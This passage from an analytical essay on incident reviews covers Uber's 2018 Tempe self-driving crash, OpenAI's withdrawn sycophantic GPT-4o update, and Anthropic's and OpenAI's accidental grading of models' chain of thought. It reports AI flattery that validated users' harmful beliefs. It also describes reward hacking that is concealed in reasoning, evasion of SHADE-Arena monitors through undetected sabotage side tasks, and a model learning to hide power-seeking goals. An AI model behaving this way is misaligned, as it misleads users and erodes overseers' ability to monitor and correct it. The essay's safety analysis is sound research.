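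Google saw something similar on real roads. Wired reports that in 2013 the company let employees use self-driving cars on their commutes and told them to stay ready to take over. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept. Google ended the trial within weeks and decided to aim for cars that needed no human backup.

These findings make Vasquez's inattention less surprising, but they don't fully explain it. People in laboratory studies miss failures when they are meant to be looking for them, whereas the NTSB thought Vasquez had deliberately looked at a show. Landsberg thought watching television had come to seem safe to her because she had completed the same route 73 times without trouble. That is plausible, but nobody can verify it from the video.

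Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by showing how badly people supervise self-driving cars and then naming the operator as the cause. This overstates the conflict, because an operator can break a clear rule in a badly designed job. But the choice of a main cause affects what people do next. If the main cause is one operator, the obvious fix is to replace her, but the next operator will face the same long, uneventful laps. The NTSB seems to have recognised this, since it addressed all six recommendations to organisations.

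### The missing rate of inattention

The NTSB established where one operator looked during one trip, but not how often Uber's other operators looked away without consequence. It had little reason to find that out, since its task was to explain a crash.

Vasquez's trip shows that a serious lapse of attention can leave no trace in an incident record. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. At 45 mph, a car covers about a third of a mile in that time. This lapse was worse than the one that killed Herzberg, but nobody was crossing, so nothing happened. Without the later crash, probably no one would have watched the video.

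Uber's count of phone violations was not a reliable measure of operator inattention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. That was a small share of its operators, who numbered 254 in Tempe alone, but the company kept records only of checks that found a violation and couldn't tell investigators how many checks it had made. If it made 20 checks, phone use was probably widespread, but if it made 2,000, phone use was rare, at least when managers looked. Most checks also followed a report, so even the total number of checks would not have given a fair estimate for the fleet.

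A random sample of ordinary footage would have done so. Suppose Uber had drawn 200 ten-minute clips from trips on which nothing went wrong, and reviewers had coded each driver's gaze as the NTSB did for Vasquez. Watching them all would have taken about 33 hours. If 30 clips showed an operator using a phone, the estimated rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 21%. (These figures are invented.) The company could then have compared operators working alone with those working in pairs to learn how the change to one operator had affected phone use.

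Uber could have collected this data, since its cars had the necessary cameras and managers could retrieve the video after a trip. It is unclear how much old footage still existed by the time of the crash, but the company could have started sampling on any day before it. The NTSB concluded that Uber could check its operators retrospectively but rarely did.

Even this sample would show only how often operators looked away. It would not give a miss rate, which is how often they failed to respond to a danger, because most clips would contain no danger. Uber already used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for pedestrians. It could also have used them to measure misses, although operators probably pay more attention on a test course than on their seventieth lap of a route in Tempe.

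### What changed after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and commissioned an outside review alongside its own. When it resumed in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph. Each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also removed the braking delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and set up a separate safety department.

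In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. This is good evidence that the software fix would have prevented the same accident. There is less evidence that operators became more attentive. The new cameras were a major improvement because they measured operators' attention continuously rather than only after an incident, but the NTSB published no figures on whether operators looked away less often. It said only that the changes "begin to address" the problem.

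The NTSB recommended that the federal road safety agency require every developer testing self-driving cars on public roads to submit a safety assessment, and that the agency check whether each developer's plan included adequate monitoring of operators. At the time, these assessments were voluntary. Sixteen companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB also urged Arizona to approve companies' plans before testing, and criticised the state for changing nothing since the crash. Pennsylvania had responded faster, publishing guidance in July 2018 that asked for either a second person in the car or extra training for the operator in tests above 25 mph. State officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance.

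### The prosecution and the candour of later overseers

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

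The case for prosecuting the operator is fairly strong. Even a just culture, which protects honest mistakes, might not excuse streaming television while responsible for a moving car. A company could also reasonably say that overseers who follow the rules have nothing to fear from such prosecutions.

But Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking the same rule and did nothing worse than fire them. Vasquez faced a felony charge because a pedestrian happened to be crossing the road. The law often punishes carelessness more when it causes harm, and there are reasons for that. Still, other overseers may think the penalty depends largely on luck, and investigators most need the account of an overseer who has just had a serious incident.

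Vasquez talked freely at first. According to Wired, a police officer read Vasquez her rights on the night of the crash and told her that a criminal case was possible but that he didn't expect one. He went on asking questions, and she kept answering. A lawyer would probably advise the next operator to say nothing. Federal law keeps NTSB reports out of civil lawsuits for damages, but that would not reassure someone worried about prison.

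Smaller penalties may discourage candour too. Adam Caplinger, an Uber operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone in a car and reported himself. When managers played him the video, he saw that he had also kept typing after the car started moving, which he had forgotten. They fired him. Uber had been encouraging operators to report their own violations, and his colleagues almost certainly knew what happened when he did. His case also shows the limits of candour, since he was trying to be honest and still left out the more dangerous part.

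None of this proves that the prosecution made later overseers less open, and no one appears to have studied whether it did. In Tempe, the investigators would have lost little if Vasquez had stayed silent, because the video and logs already contradicted her on the main points. A review would lose much more if the person who stayed silent was an engineer who had read a dangerous request and approved it. The logs might show 40 seconds of apparently careful reading, but only the engineer could explain why the request had seemed safe.

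## OpenAI's review of the flattering GPT-4o update

The overseers in the next case were ordinary users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, who rated its answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Unlike the operator in Tempe, who neglected a job that Uber had trained her to do, they did nothing wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI used such ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

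Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with users, praises them or reassures them when it ought to correct them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More worryingly, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

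In a short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a fuller review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post with the same title, compared the review to a good outage postmortem. The comparison seems fair because OpenAI explained how it trains and tests updates, admitted that some of its own testers had been uneasy, and called the launch a mistake.

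### How the clicks entered training

OpenAI trains a model like GPT-4o first on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then through reinforcement learning, in which it scores the model's answers with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

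OpenAI hasn't published the details of the thumbs signal. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks the company probably trained a separate model to predict whether a user would click thumbs up or thumbs down. Such a model can score answers that no user has seen, so fairly few clicks can influence a lot of training. Lambert also thinks this signal was too easy to exploit. When a model can earn reward in several ways, it tends to learn the easiest, and praising a business plan is easier than finding its flaw.

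Adding the thumbs signal was one of several changes in the April update. Others helped the model use its memory of earlier conversations and learn from fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI didn't say what the primary signal was.

An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can combine to cause harm. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 10 points on the primary signal. Adding the thumbs signal gives the flattering answer 6 points, and two other changes give it 3 points each. The honest answer still wins with any one or two of these changes, so a company that tested each separately would find no problem. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 2 points, and training starts to favour flattery.

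It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was. OpenAI says in the review that the update introduced it as an additional reward signal, but in its first statement the company described thumbs data as something it already used to teach its models. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in a more limited way. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have trained on the data like this before, since the company had been collecting it for a couple of years.

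### What each check showed

OpenAI's tests of the combined model before launch included an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
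| Expert testers | Whether the model seemed right in conversation | Some thought it felt slightly off |
| A/B tests | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small share of users | Users liked it |
| Flattery test | – | OpenAI had none |

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, OpenAI had built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one of these, known internally as HH, and those who used it were more likely to come back every day.

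The lack of a sycophancy test is the hardest gap to excuse. OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that models should not be sycophantic, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between trusting good test results and heeding some testers' unease. It launched the update because users in the A/B tests had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison considered the decision the biggest mistake of the episode. Lambert was more sympathetic, pointing out that researchers spend their careers improving measured scores, and that someone with many scores can easily forget that something important is missing.

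OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, complaints and internal data had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### The A/B test and the training signal

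OpenAI trained the model partly to earn thumbs up, then counted thumbs up in the A/B test to decide whether the model was good. If users enjoy flattery, both the training and the test will favour it. The test was therefore not independent confirmation, though it may have looked that way because real people were using the finished model. Side-by-side preferences and daily use have much the same weakness.

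In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can give to a message. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of A/B tests on ten earlier chatbots. A chatbot that scores well on a reward model this accurate will almost certainly do well in an A/B test that counts the same reactions, whether or not its answers are good.

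Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight training gave to predicted Love reactions. They gave each version to a random group of users, with at least a million prompts per group.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
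| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The "bye" figures reflect when users give hearts. They often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the aggressive version learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every message. Its tone also became more cheerful. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals. If Meta had chosen the version with the most hearts, it would have picked the one with the lowest helpfulness score.

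Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, mostly in chats about relationships, companionship and personal writing. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may never click anything. Thumbs data could be similarly skewed, but OpenAI hasn't published the equivalent figures.

### A plausible cause without a published experiment

The Meta experiment makes OpenAI's explanation more believable but doesn't confirm it. Han and colleagues measured tone and helpfulness, but didn't test whether their chatbots agreed with false claims. Heart reactions are also a different kind of feedback from thumbs ratings, and OpenAI's April update included changes that weren't made to the Meta chatbots.

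OpenAI could have run a similar experiment on its own update by retraining the model without the thumbs signal, changing nothing else, and comparing how much the two versions flattered people. Han and colleagues needed 256 high-end chips for one or two days per training run. OpenAI's model may have needed more, but a company with 500 million weekly users should have been able to provide them.

A single comparison might not settle the matter, however. In the invented example above, removing any one of the three changes, including the thumbs signal, would bring back the honest answer. Three changes give eight possible combinations, and OpenAI would need to try most of them to find out which changes mattered and how much.

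The company may have done some of this privately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examined what went into HH and found that the problem came from giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That is a firmer conclusion than OpenAI gives in the review, where it says only that each change "may have played a part". Neither account describes an experiment that supports its conclusion. The review therefore gives a plausible and probably important cause, but outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from human feedback.

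OpenAI said that memory sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with and without a user profile placed just before the question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. They did not test the April update, but the result suggests that memory deserved more attention than OpenAI gave it in the review.

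### How much the testers' doubts were worth

In the review, OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to its expert testers. This seems obviously correct, though hindsight bias may be part of the reason. To judge how seriously to take the testers, OpenAI would need to know how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

As an invented example, suppose that one update in ten is bad and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones. Out of 100 updates, they correctly doubt eight. If they also doubt 10% of the good updates, that adds nine false alarms, so an update they doubt has a 47% chance of being bad. If they doubt 60% of the good updates, there are 54 false alarms and the chance is only 13%. How strong a warning OpenAI ignored therefore depends on how often its testers doubt good updates.

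The review doesn't contain the figures needed to tell these cases apart. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o, too few to estimate its testers' error rates reliably, but it had built many candidates for the April update alone. Testers could record a verdict on each candidate before seeing other results. The company could later compare those verdicts with the results of more careful tests on every candidate, including the rejected ones. After a few dozen candidates, it would have a rough miss rate and false alarm rate for its testers.

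Even a 13% chance of trouble might have justified a short delay. OpenAI could have waited a week, asked the testers what bothered them, and written a few hundred prompts to check, though it presents the decision as a choice between launching and withholding the update. Launching a flattering model to hundreds of millions of people does far more harm than a week's delay, so the testers' concerns were worth checking even if such concerns were usually wrong.

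Accounts of what the testers said also differ somewhat. In the review, OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. A member of the team said HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going.

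The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, because the Slack discussion may not have counted as part of the formal testing. OpenAI also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while. But what the company should learn depends heavily on how well the testers understood the problem. If they had only a vague feeling, OpenAI needs better ways of turning such feelings into tests. If they identified the problem correctly and managers launched the update anyway, the human check worked and the company's decision-making failed.

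### Whether people prefer agreement to accuracy

OpenAI says in the review that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Researchers had suspected this for years. The best-known early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), linked sycophancy to training on human comparisons of answers. *PARROT* (2025) summarises the study as finding that reward models trained on these comparisons gave higher scores to answers that matched users' beliefs, and that further training strengthened this tendency.

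Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested users directly in three more recent experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or challenged them.

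Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to come back for similar advice. But the replies made them worse at judging their own behaviour, at least by the community's standard. They became 25% to 62% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. A company that chose between these chatbots by user ratings would have picked the more harmful one each time.

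One limitation is that Cheng and colleagues tested only replies that endorsed people's actions or disapproved of them. Users may like a tactful answer that points out a mistake and sympathises with them at least as much as flattery. The researchers had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as support.

The newest evidence complicates the idea that human feedback generally teaches flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, examined three large datasets in which people had chosen between AI answers. An automated grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, assessed how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

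| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Paid workers imagining they had asked the question | Volunteers using an open website | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

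Overall, the preference for agreement was modest, and much of it was reasonable because the users were right. When someone correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, agreeing is usually the better answer. That reason doesn't apply to invalid moral claims, yet voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, still strongly preferred agreement with them. The Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred disagreement.

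So the bias depends on who judges and what they are asked to do. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. This is always true of thumbs ratings. For example, a user who asks ChatGPT whether they were right to shout at their brother also rates its answer about their own behaviour. Chatbot Arena is similar, which may help explain its high figure, but the three collections differ in too many other ways to test Schulman's idea properly.

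Data from Anthropic suggest that OpenAI's users are not unusual in favouring replies that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, looking for cases where it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude had endorsed elaborate stories of persecution, or written intimate messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe cases were rare, and fewer than one conversation in a thousand involved serious distortion of beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for such harm received more thumbs up than average. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes gave the riskier replies higher scores.

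Collecting more clicks would not fix this. A large enough sample averages out users' random mistakes, but not a preference that most users share. Thumbs-down clicks may be more useful than thumbs-up clicks because, as OpenAI notes, they usually mean something went wrong. A company could use them to find answers worth checking without rewarding the model for avoiding a thumbs down.

OpenAI mistakenly treated millions of thumbs-up ratings as evidence that the answers were good. Users who gave a thumbs up to a kind answer were honestly reporting that they liked it, so reviewers could not point to a mistake by any user.

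### What happened to the promised fixes

OpenAI's first fix, the rollback, was only partly successful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, known as GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not restore an older version because that would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. In the review, OpenAI described the restored model as having "more balanced responses", which was presumably true compared with HH.

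GG, released in late March, had flattered users more mildly and caused no comparable scandal. HH was flattering enough for people to mock it online, so it became an incident within two days. Some warning signs had appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it had little idea how common such cases were.

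OpenAI has kept its most specific promise, to test for flattery before launch. For GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In a random sample of real answers from early A/B tests, there was 69% less sycophancy in answers to free users and 75% less in answers to paying users.

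The random sample is better than waiting for complaints. But OpenAI published only the relative change, so a 75% fall could be from 20% of answers to 5%, or from 4% to 1%. The figures also depend on an automated grader, and a model trained to satisfy a grader may learn to flatter in ways the grader doesn't detect. Automated judges can also encourage flattery. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness, it agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down.

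In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance, which its launch process had lacked in April. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Some outside evidence supports this progress. The non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

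Perhaps OpenAI's most important promise was to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, but outsiders can't easily check whether it now does. The GPT-5 system card gives sycophancy scores but no score at which the company would have held the model back. The new tests measure models, so they don't show whether the expert testers are reliable or whether managers would listen to them next time.

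OpenAI still faces the commercial pressure that favoured HH. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI has since let customers choose a "friendly" personality, among others. In 2026, after users complained that ChatGPT was as flattering as ever, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* tried five ways of getting it to flatter and found less of a problem than they described, though five informal tests are too few to settle the matter.

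Courts may uncover more than the review did. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine. Raine, a Californian teenager, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) says the Raine case brings chatbot sycophancy before a jury. Eight US states also sued OpenAI in October 2026. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) reports that their claims concern how ChatGPT earns users' trust, responds to vulnerable people and protects children.

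These are allegations, and they cover more than flattery. In the Raine case, for example, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which is a separate fault. But the allegations also show how narrow the review was. It covered an update that was available for only a few days, while Raine's conversations about suicide had begun the month before the update's release. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, but no review of the April update could have produced it.

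## Training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI that caused no visible incident

OpenAI reviewed its GPT-4o update because users noticed within days that the model was flattering them. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found a training error that users were unlikely to notice. In parts of training, both companies had scored models on their visible reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts. Developers usually try to avoid this because overseers use the reasoning as evidence.

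### Why developers try not to grade reasoning

Visible reasoning can reveal things that an action does not. In the earlier example of the deleted backups, the agent's reasoning might have included "I haven't checked, but there are probably newer copies". An engineer who read that would have had a good reason to refuse the deletion.

Training can remove that sentence without making the agent more careful. Reinforcement learning makes whatever preceded a high score more likely. The score comes from a grader, which may be a simple program or another AI model. Suppose two attempts at a programming task both cheat by copying in the expected answers, but only one admits this in its reasoning. A grader that is given only the finished code will score both the same, but one that is also given the reasoning may mark down the attempt that admitted cheating. The model might then learn to stop cheating,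 or it might learn to cheat without mentioning it.

A model's written reasoning is incomplete evidence even without this kind of training. Anthropic says in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview that it has little confidence that any leading model fully describes how it reasons. The company adds that Mythos Preview can solve much harder maths problems when it writes out its steps, so if a harmful plan needs many steps of thought, some of them will probably appear in the text. A harmful action that needs little planning might not appear there at all.

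Incident reviewers also depend on this text, for example to work out what an agent believed when it acted. If training has taught a model to leave out its bad intentions, reviewers may mistake a deliberate act for an error. The training fault could therefore stay hidden for a long time and then mislead reviewers of another incident.

### The sequence at Anthropic

The first known case involved Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot report on the risk that this model would commit sabotage and asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review it. Anthropic shared drafts with METR, which followed up with written questions and interviews (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). The questions and interviews helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about how its training might make reasoning harder to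 monitor.

Training had exposed Opus 4's reasoning to grading. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* puts this down to unclear priorities, since Anthropic seems not to have decided whether it wanted to avoid the practice. (Redwood is an AI safety research organisation, and "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for visible reasoning.)

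By the time it trained Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was trying to keep reasoning out of the reward signal. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model, published in February, discloses that a technical error let reasoning affect the reward signal in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The affected episodes came disproportionately from late in training. In all of them, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

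Two months later Anthropic disclosed a separate and much larger error. The code that calculated rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. The same error had affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so Anthropic had found and reported a tiny leak in Opus 4.6 without noticing a bigger one.

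Anthropic later found more leaks. It published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic Risk Report*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog (thezvi, 2026), quotes the new estimates.

| Model | Earlier figure | August 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Below 0.01% (first error only) | 0.2% |
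| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | – | 2.7% |

The August figures count only leaked episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may explain why the figure for Mythos Preview fell. They are also lower bounds. Anthropic admitted that it had previously believed it had removed almost all the leaks, "only to discover additional sources." It now aims to keep leaks below 0.1% of episodes, according to a news report on Webull.

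### Whether the leaks did damage

A leak matters only if the exposed reasoning changes the grader's score. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total ignores the reasoning, so the leak does no harm in that episode. But Anthropic said that in some cases the exposed reasoning had reached preference models, which score how good a whole answer seems. A preference model could easily give an answer a lower score because the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

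In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. One of its tests addressed a different problem, that a model might hide information in its choice of words or punctuation. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, which would have destroyed any such code. The model did just as well, which is good evidence that it wasn't using a code on those problems. But a model that had learned to leave out an awkward fact would also pass the test.

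SHADE-Arena is a more relevant test. Researchers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and instruct it to complete both without alerting a monitor that reads its work. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected in about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, whereas earlier models had almost never done so.

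By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic had concluded from results like these that the leaks had substantially damaged overseers' ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning. But the leaks may not be the only cause. Opus 4.6 was already much more discreet than Opus 4.5, although Anthropic now estimates that leaks affected only 0.2% of Opus 4.6's episodes. In February the company suggested two other explanations. It had trained Opus 4.6 partly on reasoning written by older models, and the model sometimes did its thinking in its answers, which graders are supposed to see.

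### Redwood's criticism of Anthropic

Redwood argued that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the first technical error, and that the second showed Anthropic had not done enough. Redwood was less worried about Mythos Preview than about later models, where a similar error could be far more dangerous. If a company can't reliably follow its own rule about what graders see, outsiders have less reason to trust its other safety measurements.

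Redwood Research also suggested some checks that take little effort, such as drawing 100 training episodes at random and looking at exactly what the grader received. If 8% of episodes leak, the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000, so this check would almost certainly have found the larger error in Mythos Preview. It would have had only about a 1% chance of finding the smaller one in Opus 4.6. To have a 95% chance of finding a leak that affects 0.1% of episodes, Anthropic would need to check about 3,000.

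Another check doesn't require anyone to read episodes. Engineers can change only the reasoning in a finished episode and run the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's normal random variation, the grader must be using the reasoning. A computer can repeat this across a very large number of episodes.

Redwood thought that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of someone's time, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks would have taken a couple of weeks. It called its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic wild speculation. It also made these estimates after it knew what the fault was, so hindsight bias probably makes the fault look easier to find than it was. But Anthropic had already found one leak, which gave it a specific reason to look for others. It is less clear whether the company still had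 time to protect Mythos Preview, because that depends on how far the model's training had progressed.

Anthropic conceded part of the criticism before Redwood made it. In the April update, it said its recent errors, which also included lapses in monitoring and security, reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models", though it did not think they posed significant risks with Mythos Preview. Redwood accepted that Anthropic relied little on visible reasoning in its case that the model was safe, and so did not treat the training errors as typical of the company's safety work. That limited reliance makes the errors more forgivable, but it also means that the poorly checked rule was one that mattered less to the company. Other such rules may be poorly checked too.

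In the same critique, Redwood praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake.

### What OpenAI found when it searched

OpenAI had built a system that automatically detects when a grader can see a model's reasoning. It ran the system over past training and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several models it had already released. The company disclosed this in May 2026 in a post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. It had sent a draft to Redwood Research, which published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

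The graders in question were AI models that read attempts and scored them. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering, OpenAI had used the faulty grader on 1.5% of attempts. It then looked for damage in several ways:

- It compared the scores of graders that could see the reasoning with those of graders that couldn't. They disagreed about as often as two graders that both couldn't see it but had slightly different instructions.
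- It tracked a "monitorability score", a measure of how useful a model's reasoning is to a monitor, through the affected part of training. The score stayed fairly constant.
- It repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It deliberately exposed reasoning to graders in separate experiments. All but one of these involved more affected samples than any released model, and they did not change the features of reasoning that OpenAI measured.

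OpenAI concluded that the leaks were unlikely to have done much damage. Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. The repeat training is especially welcome because OpenAI's review of the flattering GPT-4o update described no such experiment.

### What OpenAI's tests could have missed

Comparing the graders can detect only fairly large effects. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree on, say, 3% of attempts because their instructions differ. If seeing the reasoning changed another 1% of scores, OpenAI might not be able to distinguish that from ordinary disagreement. But that 1% could still affect a lot of training. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The faulty grader would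 then have covered up to 150 billion tokens, and 1% of that would be 1.5 billion.

Redwood also describes a kind of damage that the monitorability score could miss. Suppose a model mentions in 0.1% of the affected attempts that it wants to gain power, and the grader penalizes it only in those attempts. The model may learn to stop mentioning this goal without otherwise changing its reasoning. The monitorability score would barely change, but OpenAI would no longer have the most important evidence about the model's goals.

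In this example, a monitor could still catch many harmful actions, because the model would probably have to think through how to carry them out. The monitor would mainly lose early evidence that the model had a dangerous goal. Redwood thought it plausible but unlikely (roughly 3%) that the leaks had taught the affected models to suppress something like this. OpenAI's staff may have been able to rule out the most obvious version by reading enough attempts, but they had not published evidence that would let outsiders rule it out.

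The separate experiments help with some of these worries, and Redwood found them compelling for the features OpenAI had measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. But training may change different features at different speeds, and Redwood wanted similar experiments on rare admissions of bad intent. OpenAI also withheld the total amount of training, which is commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't calculate how strong the pressure on the reasoning was.

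Redwood thought OpenAI's post looked very reasonable to a reader who assumes that the missing facts would support it, but would be "absolutely not convincing" to one who suspects OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively. The outside review did improve the post. Redwood complained in its first draft that crucial information was missing, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions.

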